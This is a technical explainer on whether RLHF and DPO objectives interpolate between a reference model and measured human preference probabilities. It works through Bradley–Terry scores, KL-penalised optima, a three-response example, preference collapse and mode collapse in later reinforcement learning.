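# Do preference-tuning losses interpolate between a reference model and measured human preferences?

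## Preference data, the reference policy and a three-response example

Preference tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, has also trained on good answers written by people. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. A second term in the training objective keeps the model close to its starting point. The regularisation weight, λ, sets the strength of this term.

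When λ is high, the tuned model barely differs from the model it started as. As λ falls towards zero, most of the standard training losses (a loss is the quantity that training minimises) lead to a model that always gives a single response, or to a mixture of responses that the starting model still skews. Neither result reproduces the human judgements. If two thirds of people favour one answer over another, a model that reproduced their judgements would give the first answer twice as often as the second. A case with only three possible responses is enough to show most of the mathematics.

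### How comparisons become training data

Researchers treat a language model as a *policy*, a rule π(y|x) that gives a probability to every response y for each prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with one response that recommends coffee and another tea. Neither response is wrong, and people will differ in which they prefer.

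*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output a labeller would favour. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels to push the fine-tuned model towards outputs with high predicted reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) combined the reward model and the reinforcement learning into a single loss, DPO, computed directly on the comparisons.

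The theory uses a simplified version of the data. A prompt comes from some pool, the model generates two different responses, and a person picks a winner and a loser. Real data collection can be close to this. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used crowdworkers who held conversations with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one or, when the task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

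The *preference probability*, p*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), is the share of human judgements that favour y₁ over y₂ for prompt x or, strictly, the share that would do so with an unlimited number of raters. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that the vast majority of datasets either use one rater per comparison or publish only the aggregated verdict, so the share is often unavailable.

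The datasets do show that people often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement between labellers on the summary comparisons in its training data. Agreement between labellers and researchers, measured separately, ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time. These agreement rates can be roughly converted into preference probabilities. Two independent raters who each favour y₁ with probability p agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time, so 73% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 if every pair were equally contested. Real pairs are not equally contested, and some must be much closer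 to an even split.

### The reference policy and the hold on drift

The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference tuning, normally already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Training starts from π_ref and penalizes the policy for moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from π_ref can get high but meaningless scores. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The weight on this penalty is λ, which Rafailov and colleagues, like many others, call β.

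The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)], which is the average of log [P(y)/Q(y)] over responses drawn from P. It is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping them changes its value. RLHF uses the *reverse* direction, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over what the tuned policy produces. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that this discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference. The *forward* direction, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over what the reference produces and grows when the tuned policy gives those responses too little probability. If the policy gives any of them zero probability, the forward divergence is infinite, which is why *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direction mass-covering. Suppose the reference gives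 some response a probability of 0.4 and the tuned policy always gives that response. The forward divergence is then infinite, but the reverse divergence that RLHF uses is only log(1/0.4), or about 0.92 with natural logarithms, even though the policy has collapsed onto one response.

### From scores to a policy that matches preferences

Preference probabilities concern pairs, and a policy concerns single responses. To compare the two, most of this literature relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r*(y) for a given prompt, and that

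p*(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp r*(y₁) / [exp r*(y₁) + exp r*(y₂)] = σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even split, and a lead of log 2 gives odds of two to one. Only differences matter: adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities as they were.

Now look for a policy whose own ratios reproduce those probabilities, so that for every pair

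π*(y₁) / [π*(y₁) + π*(y₂)] = p*(y₁ ≻ y₂).

Turning both sides into odds gives π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = exp(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)). Since this holds for every pair, π*(y) divided by exp r*(y) must be the same number for every response. The probabilities also have to sum to one, which fixes that number, and the result is

π*(y) = exp r*(y) / Z, with Z = Σ exp r*(y′) over all responses y′.

The scores are determined only up to a constant, but that constant multiplies the numerator and denominator equally and cancels, so there is exactly one such policy. Xiao and colleagues call it the *preference-matching policy*, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) calls it BT-optimal. Neither π_ref nor λ appears in the formula. Human preferences alone determine π*, so any remaining influence of the reference on a tuned model is a departure from π*.

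All of this depends on scores that fit the preferences, and such scores may not exist. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that they exist exactly when, for every three responses, the log-odds of y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁ sum to zero. Cyclic preferences fail this condition, as when people favour coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee. Preferences with a consistent ranking can fail it too. If the odds are two to one for a over b and three to one for b over c, Bradley–Terry requires six to one for a over c, or 85.7%. If only 70% of people favour a over c, the ranking a, b, c still holds, but no set of scores fits all three numbers and no policy matches all three pairs.

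### Three responses

Hu and colleagues tested several losses on a problem small enough to solve by hand, with a fixed prompt and three responses, a, b and c. They set the preference-matching policy π* to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the reference policy to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Each response's score is the logarithm of its probability under π* plus a shared constant, and setting the score of c to zero determines that constant.

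| Response | Reference policy π_ref | Preference-matching policy π* | Score r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.6 | log 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.3 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The preference probabilities come from normalizing within each pair of responses. Normalizing the reference policy's probabilities the same way shows how far they are from the human preferences.

| Pair | Preference probability p* | Same ratio under π_ref |
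|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.6/0.9 = 0.667 | 0.500 |
| a over c | 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 | 0.667 |
| b over c | 0.3/0.4 = 0.750 | 0.667 |

The reference policy produces a and b equally often, although people prefer a to b by two to one. To get from π_ref to π*, training has to raise the probability of a by half, halve that of c, and cut that of b by a quarter, even though people prefer b to c in three comparisons out of four.

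π* is close to π_ref. KL(π*‖π_ref) is about 0.088 and KL(π_ref‖π*) is about 0.092. For a policy π that always gives response a, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.92, about ten times as large as for π*. Two independent raters would agree on about 65% of the example's comparisons, averaged over the three pairs, which is within the range of agreement rates in real datasets but towards the low end.

The example has only three responses, but a real prompt has far too many possible responses for anyone to tabulate π*. One of the models that Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

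### The exact optimum and the training run

In the three-response test, the policy is three adjustable numbers passed through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities. This policy can come arbitrarily close to any distribution over a, b and c, and Hu and colleagues trained it until it stopped changing. Training on each loss therefore gives a policy very near that loss's *exact optimum*, the policy that minimizes the loss given unlimited data and no restriction on the policy's form. Xiao and colleagues explicitly adopt two of the assumptions as working hypotheses: that the model can represent every distribution over responses, and that training finds the global solution.

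Most theorems about these losses concern the exact optimum, the policy that training moves toward. If that optimum is not π*, then more raters, a larger model and longer training all bring the result closer to the wrong policy. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping, a common remedy for overtuned models, can limit the damage but leaves the optimum biased.

A real training run departs from the exact optimum for several reasons, the simplest of which is finite data. A hundred raters comparing a with b would give a share near 0.667, with a standard error of almost five percentage points, while a single rater would give a share of either 1 or 0.

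Limited flexibility is a subtler problem, because more data cannot fix it. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example. Three responses have true scores 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making the first response more likely therefore always makes the second less likely. The policy starts out uniform, and almost all the comparisons in the dataset are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, and the second response, the best of the three, becomes less likely. The average score falls below that of the reference policy, even though the labels reflect the true scores and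 the supply of data is unlimited. The example is deliberately restrictive, and the argument relies on λ being large, so it proves that such failures are possible but does not show how often they happen in large networks. Wills and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from the failure of the Bradley–Terry model itself. In their bounds, added capacity can remove the first kind of error but does not affect the second.

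Developers also stop training early and use weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, so the loss does not reach its minimum. Hu, He and Wipf, three of the four EXPO authors, proved in an earlier paper, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), that the derivation linking DPO to RLHF no longer strictly holds under such constraints. In response, Kong, Hu and colleagues rederived DPO in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) in a way that remains valid under these constraints.

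Chen and colleagues measured how large the combined gap can be. They took four publicly available tuned models and counted how often each model gave the response raters preferred at least as high a probability as the other response. The models did so in 40% to 42% of comparisons, or 53% to 54% after a correction for response length. Chen and colleagues also computed what exact optimisation with the true rater shares would have achieved over a range of values of λ, and the median results ran from 73% to 99%. These idealised results are for training on the same comparisons used in the test, which the four models may never have seen, so part of the gap could be a failure to generalise to new prompts.

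## What it means for a loss to interpolate

Whether a loss interpolates depends on its exact optimum, not on how close a training run gets to it. In the abstract of a 2024 workshop paper, Hu and colleagues wrote that existing methods have limited ability to "interpolate between a pre-trained reference model and empirical measures of human preferences". To test whether a loss interpolates, one finds its exact optimum at every value of λ and tracks how it changes with λ.

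### The strong and weak criteria

Write π_λ for the policy that minimises a loss at regularisation weight λ. For most losses λ can take any positive value. The strong interpolation criterion of Hu and colleagues has three conditions, of which two are limits:

π_λ → π_ref as λ → ∞, and π_λ → π* as λ → 0.

The third condition is that, for every other λ, the optimum "interpolates between the above two extremes". If a loss has a different range for λ, such as 0 to 1, the ends of that range replace 0 and ∞.

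The weak interpolation criterion changes only the limit at the low end:

π_λ → π^δ as λ → 0,

where π^δ is the mode policy, which always gives the response that π* makes most likely. In the three-response example, both criteria require the reference, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), at high λ. At low λ the strong criterion requires (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the weak criterion requires (1, 0, 0).

The optimum cannot approach two different policies as λ falls to zero, so a loss can meet both criteria only if π* and the mode policy are the same. With finite Bradley–Terry scores and more than one response, they always differ, because exp r*(y) is positive and π* therefore gives every response some probability. They coincide only if people always choose one response over each of the others. The ratio that defines π* then becomes 0/0 for any two of the losing responses, so π* does not show how people rank those two.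 On any prompt where people disagree about the best response, a loss can meet at most one of the criteria. The better criterion for a developer depends on whether the model should always give its best answer or reflect the division of opinion.

The strong criterion also depends on the definition of π*, which Hu and colleagues have changed. In 2024 they required only that π* put responses in the same order as the preferences. Many policies do that, including (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) in the example, which barely differs from the reference. Their 2025 revision requires the ratios to match the preference probabilities exactly, so only one policy qualifies. For their negative results, however, they assume only that π* gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so those results do not depend on the Bradley–Terry model being right.

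### Preservation and exact matching

The interpolation criteria can be applied to each prompt separately, but training normally uses a single λ for all prompts, and the reference model may already match human preferences on some of them. Hu and colleagues divide the prompts into a good set, where π_ref equals π*, and a bad set, where π_ref is far from π*. A loss meets the preservation criterion if, for some λ, it can bring the policy closer to π* on the bad prompts while leaving it exactly at π* on the good ones.

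Hu and colleagues' test uses one prompt of each kind, with three possible responses to each. On the good prompt, the reference and π* are both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). On the bad prompt, the reference is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and π* is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so the reference gives the first response three times as often as the third even though people split evenly between them. They prove that DPO and its close relatives cannot meet the requirement.

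Xiao and colleagues separately require the optimum to equal π*. This requirement involves no limit, and the objective they derive from it has no weight to tune. They compute π* from a reward model's scores, so an objective can match its target and still misrepresent people's preferences if the reward model is wrong. They apply the requirement only to prompts whose answers depend on opinion or taste.

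Neither this requirement nor the strong criterion implies the other. A loss that meets the strong criterion may reach π* only in the limit, with the reference still affecting the optimum at every positive λ. Conversely, Xiao and colleagues show that maximising reward with a KL penalty gives exactly π* when λ is 1 and the reference makes all responses equally likely. But this objective fails the strong criterion, because the optimum moves past π* towards a single response as λ falls below 1.

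### What "between" could mean

Neither version of the paper defines the third condition, and other authors use "interpolate" just as loosely. For example, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL term that "simply interpolates" between the reference and a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their reward, with the weight controlling the trade-off.

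One natural meaning of interpolation is averaging, but there is more than one way to average two policies. With only two responses, a policy is a single number, the probability of the first response. Suppose that probability is 0.01 under the reference and 0.9 under π*. Averaging the two probabilities equally gives 0.455. Averaging the log-probabilities equally, then rescaling so that the probabilities of the two responses sum to one, gives 0.23. As the weight λ varies, both averages pass through every value from 0.01 to 0.9. They differ only in which value they give at a particular λ, so relabelling λ would remove the difference.

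With three responses, the two averages can trace different paths between the endpoints. Take a reference of (0.89, 0.10, 0.01) and a π* of (0.01, 0.10, 0.89). Averaging the probabilities keeps the middle response at 0.10 throughout. Averaging the log-probabilities with equal weights and normalizing gives about (0.327, 0.346, 0.327), which makes the middle response the most likely, although both endpoints give it only 0.10. The ratio between any two responses still stays between its values at the endpoints, so this policy is "between" them in its pairwise ratios but not in its individual probabilities.

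One of the losses that Hu and colleagues propose targets a third kind of average, the average of the pair probabilities. In the shared example, equal weights give 0.583 for a over b, 0.708 for b over c and 0.762 for a over c. No policy matches all three exactly, because the first two imply 0.773 for a over c. The optimum is therefore a compromise, though in this example it is very close to all three targets.

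Averaging log-probabilities does not work for the weak criterion, because the mode policy gives some responses zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A less demanding definition uses distance. As λ falls, the optimum should never move away from π* or toward π_ref. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is a convenient measure because it stays finite even when a policy gives some responses zero probability. Averages of probabilities and averages of log-probabilities both satisfy this definition. A loss could have the correct two limits and still violate it by driving the policy to a single response at moderate λ before bringing it back to π*.

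A loss that has the limits of the strong criterion and steady distances also meets the preservation criterion. On a good prompt, π_ref and π* coincide, so the distance to π* is zero at very high λ and stays zero because it never rises as λ falls. On a bad prompt, the distance eventually falls below its starting value. A loss that meets the weak criterion cannot preserve a good prompt at every λ, because at low enough λ it reduces any spread of responses to a single one.

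### Ties and cycles

The mode policy requires a single most preferred response. The bad prompt in Hu and colleagues' preservation test has two, because π* gives the first and third responses 0.4 each. Any division of probability between those two has the same expected score, so the division at low λ depends on the regulariser. With a KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/λ), a formula that Hu and colleagues take from earlier work. Two responses with equal scores therefore keep the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of λ. On this prompt, the policy approaches (0.75, 0, 0.25) as λ approaches 0, which makes the first response three times as likely as the third even though people prefer them equally.

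Ties are not a problem for π*, which gives the tied responses equal probability. The weak criterion needs a small change to handle them, such as requiring only that the limit give no probability to responses outside the tied group.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume there are no ties, partly because an odd number of raters cannot split evenly. This does rule out ties in measured shares, but near-ties cause similar trouble. In Xiao and colleagues' example of a 51 to 49 split, the two scores differ by only 0.04. With a reference that favours neither response, the KL-penalised optimum then gives the majority response 99% of the time only when λ is below about 0.009. If opinion shifts by two points, from 51% to 49%, the mode policy switches entirely to the other response, whereas π* moves by the same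 two points.

Cyclic preferences are a bigger problem, because π* does not exist either. Liu and colleagues give the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of people rank three responses a, b, c; another third rank them b, c, a; and the rest rank them c, a, b. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2 instead of the zero that Bradley–Terry scores require, so no policy can match all three pairs. There is also no mode, because no response beats both of the others, so neither criterion has a low-λ endpoint.

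How often this happens depends on how opinions vary. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produced a cycle. They also proved that, as the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast. The proof assumes at least three raters whose rankings are drawn at random from a distribution in which no response is overwhelmingly more or less popular than the rest. Under these assumptions, the enormous number of responses a language model could give would very likely include a cycle somewhere, but the handful it is likely to give may well have none.

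Even then, π* may not exist. Liu and colleagues show that, when there are no ties, scores can put every pair in the majority's order if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycles. But π* must also match the *size* of each majority, which is a stricter condition.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Smith set as a target, which exists even when preferences are cyclic. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. In the three-way cycle it contains all three responses. In the shared example it contains only a, which agrees with the mode policy. The weak criterion could therefore be modified to require a limit that gives only responses from the Smith set.

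The strong criterion is harder to meet, because membership of a set does not determine proportions. Shi and colleagues study training methods in which two policies compete to give the response people prefer. They prove that no smooth rule for turning preference probabilities into payoffs can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

### The λ-sweep

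The check requires known preference probabilities, so it should be run on small artificial problems like the one Hu and colleagues used. The following version covers all the criteria.

1. Choose π* first, with no tie for first place, and compute p* for every pair from it. This guarantees that a matching policy exists.
2. Choose a reference policy that differs from π*.
3. Give the policy one free number per response and train it until it stops changing. Weight the two possible outcomes of each comparison by p*, so that sampling noise plays no part.
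4. Repeat the training for many values of λ, from very low to very high.
5. Plot the distance from each trained policy to π_ref, to π* and to the mode policy.
6. Run the whole sweep again with a different reference.

Hu and colleagues plotted probabilities instead of distances, using a λ of 0.00001 for low regularisation and 100 for high. The low value must be far smaller than the smallest gap between scores, or a near-tie will look like a mixture that persists as λ approaches zero.

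Training also has to converge, because an incomplete run that starts from the reference model looks just like strong regularisation. The gradient of the DPO loss shrinks in proportion to λ, so plain gradient descent would hardly change the model when λ is 0.00001. Hu and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, and trained most losses for 1,000 passes through the data. One variant of DPO converged more slowly and needed 3,000. A second run from a different starting point is an easy way to detect a stalled run.

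For the shared example, the total variation distances at the two ends of the sweep should be:

| | Distance to π_ref | Distance to π* | Distance to mode policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High λ, either criterion | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Low λ, strong criterion | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Low λ, weak criterion | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

A high λ does little to distinguish the losses, since all four that Hu and colleagues tested stayed at the reference when λ was 100. As λ decreases, a distance to π* that falls steadily to zero indicates strong interpolation. If that distance falls and then rises again while the distance to the mode policy goes to zero, the loss meets only the weak criterion.

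These two patterns can look the same if the sweep stops too early. In the example, π* lies directly between the reference and the mode policy, since its distances from them, 0.2 and 0.4, add up to the 0.6 that separates them. A loss that moves the policy toward a single response can therefore bring it close to π* at moderate λ and look successful.

A curve can be flat for several reasons. If the policy stays away from the reference even at high λ, λ is not controlling the optimum, which can happen with DPO when each pair has only one label. If the policy stays at the reference even at low λ, training may have stalled, or the preferences may be cyclic. In the three-way cycle, with each pair equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are all equal and so contain no preference. The optimum of DPO is then the reference at every λ, and the curve would look like perfect preservation.

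The second reference tests whether the low-λ result depends on the starting model. A reference that contradicts the preferences, such as (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), is a good choice. Under either criterion, the low-λ policy should be the same as with the first reference. If it differs, the reference still influences the result.

A uniform reference is a poor choice for the only sweep, because it can make a loss look better than it would with other references. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference, the distance to π* is zero at λ = 1, the exact match that Xiao and colleagues identified. With the reference (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance never falls below about 0.03.

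When the reference equals π*, the sweep tests whether a loss preserves a policy that already matches the preferences. The distance to π* should then be zero at every λ. But with a KL penalty at λ = 1, a policy that starts at π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) moves to about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

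## Reward maximisation with a KL penalty, and DPO when annotators disagree

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum as long as raters disagree at least occasionally about each pair. A short formula for that optimum shows why a KL penalty moves even a policy that already matches people's preferences.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

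Σ π(y) r(y) − λ KL(π‖π_ref),

the average reward minus λ times the drift from the reference. Dividing by −λ gives a quantity to minimise, Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/λ]. Rafailov and colleagues then gather both terms under one logarithm by defining a new policy:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y′) exp(r(y′)/λ).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π_λ) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, π_λ is the only optimum. By the same algebra, any other policy π falls short of the best achievable value by exactly λ KL(π‖π_λ) (*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, 2026). RLHF therefore amounts to fitting a target distribution that the reward, the reference model and λ determine before training begins.

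If the reward equals the true scores r*, then exp r* is proportional to π*, and the target becomes

π_λ ∝ π_ref · (π*)^(1/λ).

The log-odds between any two responses show what this means:

log [π_λ(y₁)/π_λ(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (1/λ) log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)].

Here the reference policy's log-odds always have a weight of 1 and those of human preferences have a weight of 1/λ, so lowering λ raises the total weight without reducing the reference's. In a weighted average, the weights would add up to one, and the reference would lose weight as human preferences gained it.

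### How DPO reaches the same policy

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log [π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the log Z terms cancel. Replacing π_λ with the policy in training, π, gives the DPO loss for a comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l:

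−log σ( λ log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − λ log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

To find the optimum, take a pair in which a share p of raters prefer y₁, and let u be the expression inside σ when y₁ wins. When y₂ wins, the expression changes sign. The average loss on the pair is therefore

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u),

and its slope with respect to u is σ(u) − p. The slope is zero when u = log [p/(1 − p)], which is a finite number if p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that number is r*(y₁) − r*(y₂). One policy can therefore satisfy every pair at once, and solving for its ratios gives the log-odds formula above. DPO and RLHF with the true scores have the same optimum.

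If p is 1, the slope is negative everywhere and no finite u minimises the loss. This happens when each pair has a single label, so the argument does not hold in that case.

### The two limits

Assume that a prompt has finitely many responses with finite scores, and that the reference gives each of them some probability. As λ → ∞, r*(y)/λ goes to zero for every response, the exponential goes to 1, and π_λ → π_ref. For the other limit, compare the highest-scoring response, a, with any other response y:

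π_λ(y)/π_λ(a) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(a)] · exp(−[r*(a) − r*(y)]/λ).

The gap in scores is positive, so the exponential goes to zero as λ → 0. The reference ratio in front of it is fixed, so the probability of every other response vanishes relative to that of a, and π_λ approaches the mode policy. Hu and colleagues prove both limits for DPO, and in their experiment with λ at 0.00001, DPO put all its probability on a. DPO therefore has the limits that the weak criterion requires, so it fails the strong one.

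The policies at intermediate λ are also consistent with the weak criterion. As 1/λ increases, log π_λ(y) changes at a rate equal to r*(y) minus the policy's current average score. Responses that score above the average gain probability, those below it lose probability, and the average rises. The distance to the reference never shrinks, and the distance to the mode policy shrinks steadily because the top response always scores above the average.

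### The path through the example

In the shared example, with a reference of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the formula gives the following policies and total variation distances.

| λ | Optimal policy (a, b, c) | Distance to π_ref | Distance to π* | Distance to mode policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.45, 0.39, 0.16) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.37, 0.11) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
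| 1 | (0.63, 0.32, 0.05) | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | (0.79, 0.20, 0.01) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | (0.999, 0.001, 0.000) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

As λ changes, the policy moves close to π* and then away from it. It is closest at a λ of about 1.18, where it is roughly (0.60, 0.33, 0.07). The probability of a is then correct, but b is about five times as likely as c, rather than the three times that would match people's preferences.

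Developers use values of λ well past this point. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, a 60/40 split among annotators becomes a 98/2 split in the trained model's probabilities when the reference favours neither response.

The path is different when the reference is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which contradicts the preferences. The probability of b first rises from 0.30 to about 0.43 and later falls to zero. At λ = 1 the policy is about (0.29, 0.43, 0.29), so its most likely response is b, although two thirds of people prefer a to b. The policy is closest to π* when λ is about 0.42, compared with about 1.18 for the first reference. Even a developer who knew π* therefore could not choose a single λ that is best for prompts with either reference.

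The path goes exactly through π* only for special references. Setting π_λ equal to π* in the formula and solving for the reference gives

π_ref ∝ (π*)^(1 − 1/λ).

At λ = 1 the exponent is zero and the reference must be uniform, the case Xiao and colleagues identified. When λ is above 1, the reference must be a flattened copy of π*, which in the example is about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) for λ = 2. When λ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the reference must rank the responses in reverse order, as in (0.11, 0.22, 0.67) for λ = 0.5. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning would produce such a reference, let alone on every prompt at the same λ.

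### Bias from the reference

Xiao and colleagues examine the problem with two responses at a time. Let p_ref(y₁) be the reference's probability of y₁ as a share of its total for the pair, and let p_reward(y₁) be the probability that the reward model implies after dividing its scores by λ. The tuned model's share is then

p_RLHF(y₁) = p_ref(y₁) p_reward(y₁) / [p_ref(y₁) p_reward(y₁) + p_ref(y₂) p_reward(y₂)].

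Suppose 70% of people prefer y₁, the reference model gives y₁ 90% of the time, and λ is 1. By the formula, the tuned model gives y₁ with probability 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. If the reference model gives y₁ only 10% of the time, that probability is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%, so the tuned model usually gives the response that only 30% of people prefer.

Changing λ helps in only one of these cases. With the 10% reference, a λ of about 0.28 gives 70%, and any lower value overshoots. With the 90% reference, no λ gives 70%, because the reference already exaggerates the majority view and training on human preferences can only raise the percentage further. At best, a very high λ leaves the model at about 90%.

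The calculation uses the exact 70% figure, so the bias does not come from errors in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with earlier explanations, which attributed the bias to the limits of using one reward model for many people, or to overfitting to scarce labels. More labels would reduce overfitting but would not change the 95% figure.

The extreme case is called *preference collapse*. When p_ref(y₁) is 0 or 1, p_RLHF(y₁) equals p_ref(y₁) whatever people prefer. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 have nearly the same effect. If the reference model gives y₂ 99% of the time and 70% of people prefer y₁, the tuned model at λ = 1 still gives y₂ about 98% of the time.

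Such lopsided ratios are common. In experiments on the open language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt and found that one response's share of the reference model's probability for the pair was very often close to 0 or 1. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues are unsure of the cause but suspect differences in length, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

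For example, if one response has 20 more tokens than the other, each extra token has probability one half, and the two are otherwise equally likely, then the longer response is about a million times less likely under the reference. If 70% of people prefer the longer response, that preference multiplies its odds by about 4,800 at λ = 0.1, which still leaves it more than 200 times less likely than the shorter one. The two become equally likely only when λ falls to about 0.06.

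These ratios compare exact strings, but a model can recommend tea in thousands of wordings. If people care only about the drink, every recommendation of tea has the same score, and the formula applies to their total probability. The reference model's odds between coffee and tea could be moderate even when its odds between two sentences are a million to one. The sampled pairs show that the conditions for collapse between strings are common, but they don't show how often a minority opinion disappears from all wordings.

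### When the top responses tie

The limit as λ → 0 changes if several responses share the highest score. Call this group T. Its members keep their reference ratios at every λ, as in Hu and colleagues' preservation test, and responses outside T vanish as before. The limit is therefore the reference restricted to T:

π_λ(y) → π_ref(y) / Σ π_ref(y′) for y in T, with the sum over T, and π_λ(y) → 0 otherwise.

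Lowering λ removes the influence of the reference everywhere except among the best responses, where it remains in full.

The limit also differs from training with no penalty. When λ is zero, every way of dividing the probability within T earns the same reward, so the result depends on the details of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a simplified model of reasoning, training without the penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that had the largest initial probability. With a vanishing but positive penalty, the valid strategies on a training problem keep their original proportions.

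### Mode collapse in later reinforcement learning

Ties are normal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks an answer to a mathematics or coding problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. All correct answers therefore share the top score. This method doesn't use human preferences, but its objective often has the same form as in RLHF, and several groups have studied why the resulting models lose variety.

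GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of diversity to the target distribution. They use the same log-odds formula, with general rewards in place of preference scores. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a λ of 0.001, which they describe as common, the better response is e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the responses' probability ratio stays the same as in the reference at any λ, so a correct answer that was rare relative to another correct answer remains so. *SAGE* (2026) likewise attributes the neglect of rare correct solutions to multiplying by the reference probabilities.

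*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every response keeps a nonzero probability if the reference gives it one and λ is positive. But a response with probability 10^−43 satisfies the theorem and would never be sampled in practice.

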